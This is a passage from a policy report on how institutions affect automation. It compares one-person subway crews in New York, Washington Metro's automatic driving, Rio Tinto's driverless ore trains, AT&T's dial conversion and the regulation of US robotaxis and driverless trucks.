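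By late 2008, the union had tentatively agreed to one-person trains on the L and 7 lines, with drivers getting an extra $2 an hour, according to *MTA TWU contract the tale of one person train operation*, published by the Empire Center, a think tank that campaigns for lower public spending. Both lines were already getting new signals and trains suited to the change. But the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the state agency that runs the subway, withdrew its demand, hoping for concessions on health insurance in return. The arbitrators found "no evidence" of any such bargain, Grynbaum (2009) reported, so the MTA got neither one-person trains nor the insurance concessions.

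The MTA later argued that the deal had become too expensive, because the union had raised the premium to $4 an hour and the authority would have had to hire 40 supervisors. The Empire Center's reply is convincing over the long run. A conductor earned $21 an hour, so replacing one with a $4 premium would save $17 for each hour a train ran, and 40 supervisors cost much less than hundreds of conductors. In the first years, though, the authority might have paid the premium while it still employed the conductors.

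In June 2025 the New York state legislature passed a bill that would have required a conductor on every subway train of more than two cars. The vote was 144 to 0 in the Assembly and 57 to 2 in the Senate (BillSponsor, *New York Assembly Bill 4873*, 2025). These votes support what the MIT researcher Ashley Nunes told Undark in 2018, that the public finds job losses especially hard to accept when the employer is a public body. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 19 December 2025, estimating in her memo that it would cost up to $10 million a year (Lassen, *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews*, 2025).

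That $10 million is small because the bill would mostly have kept existing staffing. One-person trains already ran on the shuttles and on some A, G, M and 5 services, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains* (2025). Extending them to the whole subway would save $221 million a year, according to an MTA cost comparison reported in Streetsblog NYC's *The Price Is Wrong*. Andrew Rein, head of the Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog, put the saving at more than $440 million in an article quoted by the Marron Institute.

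The veto changed little on the trains. The union's local president, John Chiarello, said that the contract still prohibits the MTA from expanding one-person operation on its own. That contract expired in May 2026, and the union entered talks determined to keep two-person crews, WNYC's *Transit workers vs. Gov. Kathy Hochul* reports. On 20 November, the union's executive committee rejected a tentative agreement. The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026) attributes the rejection to tougher penalties for absenteeism, so crew size was not the cause.

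New York is a strong case of institutional friction because the equipment exists, the saving is large, and the same practice works in other cities. The MTA also bears some responsibility, since it gave up its best chance in a negotiation.

### Section 13(c): jobs that end when people leave

Section 13(c) of the Urban Mass Transportation Act of 1964 also requires any American agency that takes a federal transit grant to protect its employees "against a worsening of their positions with respect to their employment". Congress wrote the clause when cities were using federal money to take over private bus and rail companies, whose workers feared losing their jobs or their union rights.

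In 1976 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the clause would let an agency that automated its trains eliminate a job only after the person who held it had retired or left for another reason. Canadian Pacific had phased out many of its firemen in much the same way after 1958.

A rule against layoffs delays the saving from automation until workers leave on their own. Suppose an agency wants to eliminate 3,000 conductors' jobs, worth $221 million a year, and 5% of the remaining conductors leave each year. After one year it saves about $11 million a year. After ten years, 40% of the conductors have gone and it saves about $89 million a year. Eliminating half the jobs takes more than 13 years. An investment that would pay for itself quickly with immediate layoffs could look poor on that schedule.

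The MTA can shorten the wait by training conductors as drivers or moving them into stations, as RATP did with its drivers. Section 13(c) does not require a second person on the train. The arbitrator's rulings on the L line were based on the union contract, which would still bind the MTA if Congress repealed Section 13(c).

### Washington: automatic driving withdrawn for fifteen years

Computers drove Washington's metro trains from the system's early years, with a driver in the cab. On 22 June 2009, a Red Line train hit a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The metro authority then switched every line to manual driving.

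The failure was in the equipment that detects trains. The signalling system sends a current through each section of track. A train's wheels short-circuit the current, so the receiver gets no signal and the system treats the section as occupied. At Fort Totten, faulty equipment produced a false signal like that of an empty track, so the system did not detect the stopped train. The system kept sending the train behind a 55 mph speed command even as the two collided, according to Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*.

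*Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (Trains, 2024) notes that investigators did not blame the automatic driving system. That system had followed a wrong command from the protection system. Switching to manual driving did not repair the track circuits, and drivers still relied on speed commands from the same equipment. It made sense only as a precaution, since a driver in control might notice a train ahead a little sooner.

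Before automatic driving could return, the authority had to fix the track circuits and convince the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), an independent regulator, that it had completed a safety certification. A 2022 review by the transit industry's association had concluded that automatic operation would make the system safer. The authority restored automatic doors on every line in the summer of 2024, a step it considered essential, according to WTOP's *Metro to begin transition to self-driving trains in December* (2024). The commission approved the Red Line work on 9 December 2024 after an in-depth review. Automatic driving began there six days later and reached the other lines by June 2025.

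Washington's transit authority withheld automatic driving for fifteen years, even though the system had not caused the accident. *Trains* says the authority did not restore it at first because it was dealing with other safety problems. The authority also had little financial reason to hurry. Mass Transit's *WMATA to begin first phase of automatic train operation on Red* reports that a driver always stays in the cab, so automatic driving saves no wages, and it was passengers who put up with the slower trips. After the authority restored automatic driving and raised speeds, an end-to-end trip on the Red Line took eight minutes less.

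After the return to automatic operation, trains developed a new fault and began to overrun stations, stopping slightly beyond the right place. The authority introduced countermeasures on 31 December 2024. Five weeks later, inspectors made an unannounced visit to a drivers' class to check that the countermeasures were in place, according to WMSC's *ATO Training Inspection* (2025). In April 2025 the Red Line had 30 overruns. Randy Clarke, who runs the authority, said this meant the trains were 99.99% reliable, according to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025). That is about one overrun in 10,000 stops, which is mostly a nuisance as long as the doors stay closed.

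Running past a red signal is much more dangerous. The authority says that no automatic train had done so by June 2025. WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun Events Presented at May 13 2025 Public Meeting* (2025) counts 42 such events across the system since January 2021, or about 0.8 a month, including yards and maintenance vehicles. At that rate the whole system would have about five in six months, and the Red Line might have one or two, so six months without one is encouraging but weak evidence. The design is a stronger argument for automatic trains, because a computer does not get distracted and miss a stop command, although it still depends on the track circuits, which failed in 2009.

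### Doors, tunnels and signals against labour

Metro lines with old tunnels can still be fully automated. Paris Line 1 opened in 1900, and RATP converted it while it carried 750,000 people a day. Station design matters more than the age of the tunnels, because levelling and strengthening a platform can cost more than the platform doors. This makes the same conversion cheaper in Paris than in London, and would do so even if every driver agreed to leave.

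Signalling explains even less of the difference. London, Washington and New York's L line all have trains that a computer can drive, but those trains still have drivers. London's have them mainly because of the cost of keeping people off the track and evacuating passengers from stalled trains.

Labour is the main reason New York trains have conductors. Running a train with one person instead of two requires cameras and screens but no new platforms, and New York has already done it on some services. Paris shows that a strong union need not stop automation if the operator can offer drivers other work. Finding that work is easier when lines are automated one at a time, whether or not anyone in Paris ever agreed to such a limit. If New York won the right to remove its conductors, it could start saving money as they left. Removing its drivers as well would bring the same bill for doors and platforms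 that London refused to pay.

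## Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains in Australia

The mining company Rio Tinto runs its own iron ore mines, railway and port terminals in the Pilbara, a remote region of north-west Australia. It can change its trains without another railway's agreement, and they carry no passengers. Since 2018 most of the trains have run without drivers, under a project called AutoHaul. Although most institutional frictions were absent, the project finished three years late and cost 80% more than planned.

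| | Plan of February 2012 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First driverless delivery | 2014 | July 2018 |
| Whole network | 2015 | December 2018 |
| Cost | $518 million | $940 million |
| Size of railway | 1,500 km, 41 trains, 148 locomotives | 1,700 km, 57 trains, 224 locomotives |

*Rio Tinto plans world-first driverless rail network* (2012) gives the planned dates, and *Rio Tinto invests US$518 million in autonomous trains* gives the original size of the railway. Rio Tinto (2018) gives the final cost. Shaun Robertson, an adviser on the company's railways, described the finished system to Jackson for Railway Gazette International in 2019.

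### How a train runs without a driver

A typical train has three locomotives and 240 wagons, carries 28,000 tonnes of ore and is 2.4 km long. A driver still prepares it, connects it by radio to the operations centre in Perth, 1,500 km away, and selects automatic mode. The driver then climbs down and turns on the automatic controls with a switch outside the cab. Blue lights on the roof warn ground staff that the train is under computer control.

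One program on the train, the Driving Strategy Engine, determines how to handle each stretch of line, using methods learned from the best human drivers. A second program operates the train accordingly. Separate protection equipment keeps the train within its movement authority, which the control system in Perth sends by radio.

At public crossings, laser scanners check the area between the barriers. If something is blocking the crossing, the system shortens the approaching train's movement authority so that the train stops before reaching it. Cameras let controllers see what is there. If a train hits something, an impact detector stops the train, and a controller watches the recorded video before letting it continue. Drivers in "rapid response" teams go out to trains that stop with a fault.

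The lasers cover only the crossings. In *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety* (Hughes, 2022), a Rio Tinto engineer listed cameras that could recognise a person on the track among the company's future projects. He also pointed out that human drivers rarely avoid a vehicle on a crossing, because a loaded train needs more than 700 metres to stop. The lasers once stopped a train about 55 metres short of a crossing where a truck had lingered, but they cannot prevent a collision if a vehicle drives onto the crossing just as the train arrives.

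Because few people go near the line, AutoHaul runs on open track without solving the vision problem that holds back driverless main-line trains. The network has 57 public crossings with warning equipment, about one every 30 km.

### What the regulator required

Rio Tinto needed accreditation, the Australian form of certification, from the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR). According to ONRSR's *Notifications of Change versus Variations of Accreditation*, an operator must eliminate the risks of a change or manage them "so far as is reasonably practicable", and must show that it has the competence and capacity to do so. Unlike the American crew rule, this test does not require the new operation to be as safe as the old one.

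There was no precedent for a driverless railway of this kind, so it was hard to decide which safety standards to apply. The regulator, ONRSR, approved the railway in stages, as Doggett (2018) explained on its behalf in *Regulator approval process for autonomous heavy haul freight trains in Australia*. The first approval covered a single movement in a yard, and later ones covered a series of journeys under controlled conditions. Trains were first driven manually with the new signalling, then manually with computer advice, then automatically with a driver on board, and finally with no staff on board.

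The regulator examined the crossings, collision detection, staff training and the protection of people working on the track. Independent assessors in France, Italy, England and Australia also had to sign off on the system's safety. Lido Costa, AutoHaul's principal engineer, called getting the regulator's approval "one of the biggest challenges", according to the National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. His team took officials on test runs during development so that they knew what they were being asked to approve.

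The stages let the company build a record before it had full permission. TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous trains get regulator's go-ahead in Australia* (2018) reports that by May 2018 the company's trains had driven themselves for more than 3 million km with a driver ready to take over. That distance is far too short to measure the rate of rare accidents, but the trips showed how the equipment behaved in daily service. ONRSR granted accreditation with conditions on 16 May.

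### Workshops, software and approval

Rio Tinto hired a signalling company, now part of Hitachi, to produce a concept design in 2006, according to Hitachi. It announced a first version of the project in 2009, then paused it when the market fell. Rio Tinto completed a full feasibility study only in 2011, so about half of the twelve years between the concept design and full operation passed before it committed to the final plan.

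Mechanical work caused the next delay. In June 2016, Andrew Harding, who ran the company's iron ore business, admitted to "an underestimation of the mechanical work", according to Engineering News' *World’s biggest robots delay dims zeal to automate mine trains*. Workshops had to fit electronically controlled brakes to every locomotive and about 13,000 wagons while the railway was running at full capacity and annual production was rising from 230 million to 312 million tonnes. Engineers also had to install the new signalling on top of the old so that trains could keep running.

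Rio Tinto had fitted the equipment to its locomotives, but the software to run them without drivers took longer and proved harder to develop, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto reignites driverless trains*, and financial analysts heard that the system might have "fatal flaws". In April 2016, months after the planned completion date, the trains were still being tested. Hoyle (2016) reported in *Rio Tinto Trims Iron-Ore Production Amid Driverless-Train Delays* that the company had lowered its 2017 production forecast from 350 million tonnes to between 330 and 340 million because of the delay. Later in 2016, Rio Tinto moved completion to the end of 2018.

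Approval accounts for much less of the delay. The OECD notes that trials in 2015 came before the approval process began. ONRSR's officials made their site visits in the 18 months before May 2018, and engineers were still finishing the installation for the first part of that period. AutoHaul was broadly complete by mid-2017, so the company waited at most about eleven months for permission alone, and it ran trains with drivers supervising during that time. It also met the completion date it had set in 2016, though it may have allowed time for approval when it chose that date.

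Once the system worked and had approval, it spread quickly. The first driverless delivery ran on 10 July 2018. By October the company was running an average of 34 driverless trains a day, according to Railway Age's *Rio Tinto completes Pilbara automation*, and by February 2019 it had converted 51 of its 57 trains. It left drivers on the other six because their wagons and locomotives were near the end of their service lives.

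By this report's definition, driverless ore haulage became technically easy only in about 2018. Driverless operation then spread through the company in seven months. Single ownership meant that Rio Tinto could put the finished system on every suitable train without anyone else's agreement, though it did not make the engineering fast. When the company opened a new mine at Gudai-Darri, it connected another 166 km of track to the automated network.

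### The drivers

Rio Tinto began consulting drivers and unions after the 2011 study and told them it wanted more productivity, not fewer staff. Costa said the intention was for nobody to lose their job. Some drivers in an ageing workforce left, and the company kept enough drivers to do yard work and recover stopped trains. It put drivers, controllers and maintenance workers on a team that helped fix problems and trained their colleagues, because Costa thought staff would rather hear about the change from people who knew the job.

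The union's account is much less positive. In *Rio Tinto Autohaul in the Pilbara* (Busson, 2019), the head of the union's Western Australian branch said that managers met workers individually in 2013 and 2014 but never followed up. Drivers later sat in remote depots with little to do but wait for a train that needed resetting. He praised the aim of avoiding forced redundancies, but said workers suspected the company of using discipline to push people out. He said the union had fought an unprecedented number of unfair dismissal cases in two years.

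Busson asked for voluntary redundancy, retraining and a share of the gains. He did not ask the company to keep drivers on the trains, and neither side describes a strike or contract clause that held up the project. Drivers in the Pilbara do have bargaining power. In 2023, about 400 of them threatened industrial action at BHP, a neighbouring mining company. Rio Tinto's drivers used what power they had to seek better terms.

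### What the company gained

Automatic trains do not stop to change drivers, which Rio Tinto expected to save two hours per train per day. Across 51 trains, that is 102 hours a day, equivalent to more than four extra trains. On a section that takes about 25 minutes, running times varied by up to five minutes either way with human drivers and by about 30 seconds under computer control. Controllers can therefore plan more precisely where trains will pass each other on single track.

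Robertson called the payback "very attractive", but the company has not published the calculation. At a 5% discount rate over 30 years, $940 million is equivalent to about $61 million a year. Across 330 million tonnes, that is 19 cents a tonne, nearly a tenth of the $2 a tonne that rail typically cost in 2016. At a 10% discount rate, which is more usual for a mining company, it is 30 cents a tonne.

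Wage savings would cover only part of the cost. In 2013 the bank Credit Suisse estimated that automation could eventually halve the drivers' wage bill. If Rio Tinto had 400 drivers, as BHP did in 2023, and each cost $150,000 a year, that would save $30 million a year. The rest has to come from using less fuel and moving more ore with the same trains. Faster trains increase output only when the railway is the bottleneck. Rio Tinto expected AutoHaul to help it ship 353 million tonnes a year, but in 2019 it forecast only 320 to 330 million because of problems at its mines.

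Robertson said the biggest safety gain was on the roads. According to *Rio Tinto rolls out ‘world’s biggest robot’ in Pilbara*, the company no longer has to drive crews to and from trains mid-journey, which had required almost 1.5 million km of road travel a year.

The driverless trains have had collisions. Early on 13 May 2024, one ran into the back of 222 loaded wagons that had broken away from another train. The fullest account is *‘A catastrophic failure of safety systems’* (2024), by the Mining and Energy Union, a partisan source. According to the union, controllers had meant to let a relief locomotive approach the wagons but sent the override to the wrong train. The override, which the company had introduced after an earlier collision, relied on a driver on board to stop short. Six workers were at the far end of the wagons, though Rio Tinto said that nobody had been in the vicinity.

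The union's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, a safety procedure written for trains with drivers failed when controllers applied it to a driverless train, and the driving software did not cause the collision. According to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau did not pursue the collision, but the rail regulator was still investigating it. The railway fully reopened within a week.

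### Why other railways have not followed

BHP, Fortescue and Roy Hill also run ore railways in the Pilbara under the same regulator, so AutoHaul should have spread to them most easily. But Rio Tinto's delays gave them a reason to wait. In 2016 BHP had no immediate plans for driverless trains and Fortescue had none at all. Roy Hill had just built its railway and could have included automation from the start, but it was not convinced that the returns justified the risk.

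Other railways have been slow to copy AutoHaul despite its later success. BHP still had its 400 drivers in 2023. Unions at Fortescue were negotiating agreements that cover train drivers in 2026, according to a briefing by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The Mining and Energy Union said in 2024 that Rio Tinto was licensing AutoHaul to other mine operators. The slow spread is consistent with a saving that is worthwhile for a railway short of capacity but modest for others.

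Isolated driverless freight lines are much older than AutoHaul. The Muskingum Electric Railroad in Ohio, a short private line that served a power company, began hauling coal without crews in the late 1960s. It worked for decades, but ordinary American railways did not copy it. Like Rio Tinto's network, it had one owner and one cargo, and its trains ran back and forth on the same track.

Rio Tinto could fit new brakes to all its wagons because they never leave its railway, whereas wagons on the shared American network pass from one company's trains to another's. The need for owners to coordinate had already slowed positive train control, which required much smaller changes to the equipment. An American railway would also have to protect far more crossings, or persuade the public to accept trains that cannot detect people on the track.

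The financial case for driverless trains is usually weaker too, because replacing a two-person crew saves little labour. Undark describes Rio Tinto as a rare exception because changing crews in the outback costs so much.

New York Air Brake, which supplied AutoHaul's Driving Strategy Engine, planned to test a computer-driven freight train on 48 miles of track in Colorado in August 2019. At the time, an analyst at the investment bank Cowen told Pressman he expected extensive automation in the industry within five to seven years. Seven years later, the large American freight railways still run their trains with two-person crews.

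## Telephone switching at AT&T: slow automation inside one company

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century. It controlled its own network, as Rio Tinto owned its whole railway, but it took far longer to replace the operators who connected calls by hand than the twelve years Rio Tinto took to remove its drivers. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, on 4 June 1978.

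AT&T was slow to automate telephone switching even though it had capital, experienced managers and a subsidiary, Western Electric, that made its equipment. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used the company's archives to work out why. They divide the delay into about thirty years in which AT&T tested automatic switches without adopting them, and almost sixty more in which it spread them through the network.

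### What operators did besides connecting calls

In a manual exchange, a lamp on the switchboard lit when a customer wanted to make a call. An operator asked for the number and plugged a wire into the right socket, or passed the call to a second operator who completed it. With a dial telephone, dialing sent electrical pulses that moved a series of selectors at the exchange to connect the two lines.

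Independent telephone companies used Strowger's switch long before AT&T did. AT&T's engineers studied installations in Chicago, Dayton and other cities in 1904, so automatic switching was already technically easy by the definition used here. But in its own trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found that automatic switching "did not permit any material savings or better service than manual". According to an economic history article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, managers also thought that operators gave a flexible, attentive service no machine could match, and that dialling shifted work onto the customer.

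The machines did not match operators on speed and errors until around 1917. That year AT&T's engineers recommended them for large cities with several exchanges, where they expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators. Much of the delay in the first thirty years therefore came from waiting for better machines. The rest of the delay arose because operators did many things besides connecting calls, and AT&T had to find another way to do each of them.

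| What the manual system relied on | What AT&T had to change |
|---|---|
| Callers asked for an exchange by name, then four digits | Put letters on the dial, and issue new numbers and directories |
| Operators timed calls and wrote the billing tickets | Give this work to other staff |
| Operators helped callers who were lost or in trouble | Set up separate information and emergency services |
| Operators passed calls between exchanges | Build switchboards that could link manual and dial exchanges |
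| Customers only had to speak | Replace their telephones and teach them to dial |
| Wages were the main variable cost | Change the accounts, and ask regulators to approve new rates |

Preparing an exchange took two to three years. The switch-over took a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday, when technicians cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected them to the new equipment.

Feigenbaum and Gross tested whether a switch-over affected telephone work beyond the switchboard. No complete list of switch-overs existed, so they and their assistants read more than 26,000 newspaper pages, added an AT&T list of large cities, and found 688 cities that had switched by April 1940. They used the 1910 to 1940 censuses to compare changes in telephone staff after a switch-over with changes in cities that had not switched. They limited this comparison to 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people,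 261 of which had switched, because cities of that size usually converted all at once.

After a switch-over, the number of operators fell by about 36%. (Feigenbaum and Gross estimate a fall of 0.443 in the natural logarithm, which is 36%, though they describe it as "nearly 50%".) Telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers, and fewer electricians. The exchanges clearly reorganised their work. The staff figures don't show how many years AT&T needed to learn how to do this. The evidence for that comes from internal company histories, whose writers also complained about the early machines.

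### Two changes that pay only together

Suppose a telephone company has two tasks, connecting calls and billing for them. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year, compared with doing both tasks by hand.

| What the company automates | Wages saved | Cost of equipment | Cost of mismatch | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting only | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Billing only | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
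| Both | 4 | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The mismatch arises because each task depends on how the company does the other. If a machine connects the calls, no operator is on the line to write the billing ticket. If a machine does the billing, it has no record of calls that operators connect by hand. A manager who considers each change separately will reject both, even though making them together is profitable.

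The model in Feigenbaum and Gross has the same structure, with one central task that affects all the others. If the mismatch costs more than automating the central task saves, automating that task alone loses money even if the machine is free. Automating everything may not pay off either if the equipment is too expensive. In the example, equipment at $2 million per task would eliminate the gain from changing both. This fits AT&T's early trials, when the switches were poor and the company had not yet worked out the other changes.

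Once AT&T knew which changes were needed, it could make them all itself, unlike the dozens of railways that had to coordinate on positive train control.

The economic historian Paul David told a similar story about factories in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Light bulbs were on sale by 1880, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one engine through belts, so its owners stacked the floors around that engine, as History News Network explains. Replacing the engine with one large motor did not change the building or the flow of work. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work. *From Shafts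 to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates that shift to 1880–1930. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links the new kind of factory to the jump in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that a similar need for redesign may explain the slow returns from AI in firms.

### Why small towns waited

After Norfolk, AT&T had a procedure it could repeat in each town, so redesign can't explain why it needed another sixty years. Town size explains more. The table ranks the cities in the sample, which excludes New York, by 1910 population.

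| Rank by population | Share with some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
| All others | 7% |

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this to the way telephone networks grow. An exchange with *N* customers has *N*(*N* − 1) ÷ 2 possible connections:

1,000 customers: 499,500

10,000 customers: 49,995,000

If the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, an exchange with ten times as many customers saves about a hundred times as much by automating. Small towns then have to wait until the equipment becomes much cheaper or the town grows. Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when its exchange was automated.

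The link with size is solid, but this explanation probably overstates the savings in big cities, because most pairs of customers never call each other. Between 1902 and 1917, before AT&T installed any dial telephones, the number of US telephones grew 4.9 times, calls grew 4.3 times and the industry's employees only 3.3 times. National totals may hide rising costs in the largest cities, where a call could pass through three operators, but they don't show costs growing with the square of the number of customers. Fixed costs would also favour automation in big cities, because a large exchange spreads the price of its equipment over more calls.

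Automation could save money early on at the smallest exchanges, where a few calls a day did not justify paying an operator around the clock. Some independent companies bought Strowger's switches for that reason. According to the Richmond Fed, AT&T's regional subsidiaries, called Bell companies, used automatic switches in small markets until they had enough calls to justify an operator.

City size also leaves much of the timing unexplained. Lawrence and Lowell, similar Massachusetts mill towns ten miles apart, switched in December 1924 and March 1939. Managers of AT&T's regional companies decided when to convert each exchange, and headquarters only gave advice. Among cities that had switched by 1940, population and state together account for about 31% of the variation in timing. The city data stop in 1940, when 40% of Bell telephones were still manual, so extending the size explanation to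 the last four decades is an extrapolation.

### Unions, regulators and capital

AT&T's unions do not seem to have slowed automation. A companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), found that cities where operators had unionised by 1920 were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have switched by 1940, after allowing for size, income and other differences, compared with an average of 13% for all cities. Managers may have automated partly to escape unions, but the link between unionisation and timing is weak, and company-run unions replaced the independent ones in the early 1920s.

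High turnover among operators also made it easier to cut jobs. AT&T's internal memos reported rates as high as 40% a year. At that rate, 64% of an exchange's operators would leave during two years of preparation and 78% during three, and the company could fill the gaps with temporary staff. Only 5% of the subway conductors in the New York example left each year.

AT&T's own growth, rather than a labour shortage, seems to have pushed it to automate. Its managers did worry about a shortage, and a 1930 memo warned that the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities. But AT&T did not automate earlier in cities where more young women already had jobs.

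Regulators gave AT&T a reason to buy machines. From 1913 it was in effect a regulated monopoly, and regulators set its rates to limit profit to a percentage of invested capital. More equipment therefore justified higher rates, and newspapers often reported a rate increase alongside a switch-over. AT&T needed approval for new rates, but that was part of the two to three years of preparation for each exchange. The conversions continued despite newspaper coverage of the lost jobs and a 1940 congressional hearing where union representatives argued against AT&T's executives.

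Capital costs better explain the delay. Each exchange needed new switches, telephones and sometimes a new building before automation saved any money. Installations slowed after the Great Depression began and almost stopped during the Second World War, when the government restricted the use of copper. Feigenbaum and Gross think these interruptions were too short to explain the whole delay. In small towns, though, they attribute it mostly to capital costs, because the equipment cost more than the operators it replaced.

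Weak competition is harder to rule out as a cause. Feigenbaum and Gross note that Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and that Australia took from 1912 to 1991. Both had state-owned telephone services, so the American system of regulation was not the cause. But neither country had much competition in telephones, and in America the independent companies automated first. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that competitors would have split the market, leaving each company with fewer calls to cover the cost of its machines. They cite research finding that cement plants facing more competition were less likely to buy efficient kilns.

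AT&T's experience shows that automation can take decades even when no union or regulator opposes it. Some of the delay came from redesigning the work and some from poor early machines. After 1919, the main cause was probably the small saving from automation in small towns.

### Operators and the young women who came after them

A switch-over removed many of a city's operator jobs overnight, which makes its effects easier to measure than those of gradual automation. Telephone operation employed about 4% of young, white, American-born working women in 1920. Because most women changed their names when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to trace 16,253 operators from the 1920 census to the 1930 census and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They compared these women with neighbours of similar age and background who had other jobs, in cities that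 switched and cities that did not.

Operators whose city automated its telephone switching were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators at the next census, a drop of about a third. Women over 25 did worst and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators of any age who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. The census did not record wages until 1940, so this last figure is based on typical pay in each occupation and misses pay cuts within an occupation.

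A 1933 survey by the government's Women's Bureau covered two cities. Of 78 displaced operators, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later, 33 had jobs elsewhere, and 27 were in neither group. Many of the 33 with jobs elsewhere had first been unemployed for a time and were earning less than before.

Young women who reached working age after the switch-over did much better. The switch-over permanently removed nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women in a city, but their employment rate did not measurably change. More of them became secretaries and waitresses. Most of the extra secretaries worked in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests employers found new uses for workers who would otherwise have gone to the telephone company. Women aged 16 to 20, the youngest group, shifted toward restaurant work, and their typical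 pay fell by about 2%.

These estimates are too imprecise to rule out some harm. The best estimate of the change in employment is almost zero, but the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, slightly more than the 0.66-point fall in operator jobs. A 10% rise or fall in wages could also have gone undetected. The operators were also a favoured group. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, and young white women could take office jobs that were closed to many others.

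The health of the local economy mattered too. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after a switch-over.

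## Driverless cars and trucks

Most of the companies automating road transport came from outside the industry and had no drivers to replace, whereas AT&T owned the telephone exchanges it automated and employed the operators it replaced. Cars are also harder to automate than trains, because a car has to steer, read traffic lights and predict what pedestrians will do on streets that nobody can fence off. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo first let the general public ride with nobody at the wheel in October 2020, in Phoenix, Arizona. By the definition used here, driving in a mapped city in ordinary weather became technically easy only in the early 2020s, about forty years after the first unattended metros.

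### Where they run in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest American operator. It has about 4,000 cars in 15 cities across eight states and gives more than half a million paid rides a week, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). That is about 18 rides per car per day. In May 2024 it gave 50,000 rides a week, according to *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh).

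Growth has slowed since then. Sacra, a research site for investors, puts the weekly figure at 450,000 in December 2025, so the increase in 2026 has been far smaller than in 2025. In California, rides dipped over the summer, when Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Rides then reached a record 1.53 million in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

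Robotaxis are still a tiny part of road traffic. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, an annual rate of about 133 million. That is about 0.04% of the more than 300 billion miles Californians drive each year. Driverless metros account for a larger share of the world's railway track, but they have grown much more slowly than Waymo, whose weekly rides rose tenfold in less than two years.

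Waymo has several rivals. Amazon's Zoox, whose cars have no steering wheel, opened to riders in Las Vegas in September 2025. Tesla began autonomous rides the same year but operates at a much smaller scale than Waymo. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was giving 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by October 2025.

Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage, and most of them run in Texas. Aurora, the leading company, started hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026 and that the carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system. One long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so Aurora's total is about four years of work for one driver. Roush, which fits the equipment, aims to be equipping trucks at a rate of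 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners have also started a service in Texas.

### Who gives permission

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles, while the states license drivers and set traffic and insurance rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets design standards, and manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet them. The agency can investigate defects and order recalls, but it does not approve a car before sale. A company that adds sensors and software to an ordinary car with a steering wheel therefore does not need federal certification of how the car drives. By contrast, a railway could not use positive train control until the rail regulator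 had approved its safety plan.

Federal rules still hinder driverless vehicles where they assume a vehicle has a driver. A car without a steering wheel needs an exemption. The driver of a stopped truck must set out warning triangles, which a driverless truck cannot do. Waymo and Aurora asked in 2023 to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The federal truck regulator refused in December 2024, then granted a temporary waiver in October 2025.

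State rules differ much more.

| | Texas | California | New York (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a car run with nobody at the wheel? | Yes, under a 2017 law | Yes, with permits | No |
| What the company must do | Under a 2025 law, obtain an authorisation by declaring that its vehicles meet listed conditions | Earn separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use, plus another to carry paying passengers | Test with a licensed driver behind the wheel |
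| Heavy trucks | Same rules as cars | Testing only, since August 2026 | Driver required |

Texas and California differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. In Texas a company declares that its vehicles are safe, and the state has to act if it thinks otherwise, while in California the company has to persuade the state at every stage and again when it expands. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion from five counties to 18, including Sacramento and San Diego.

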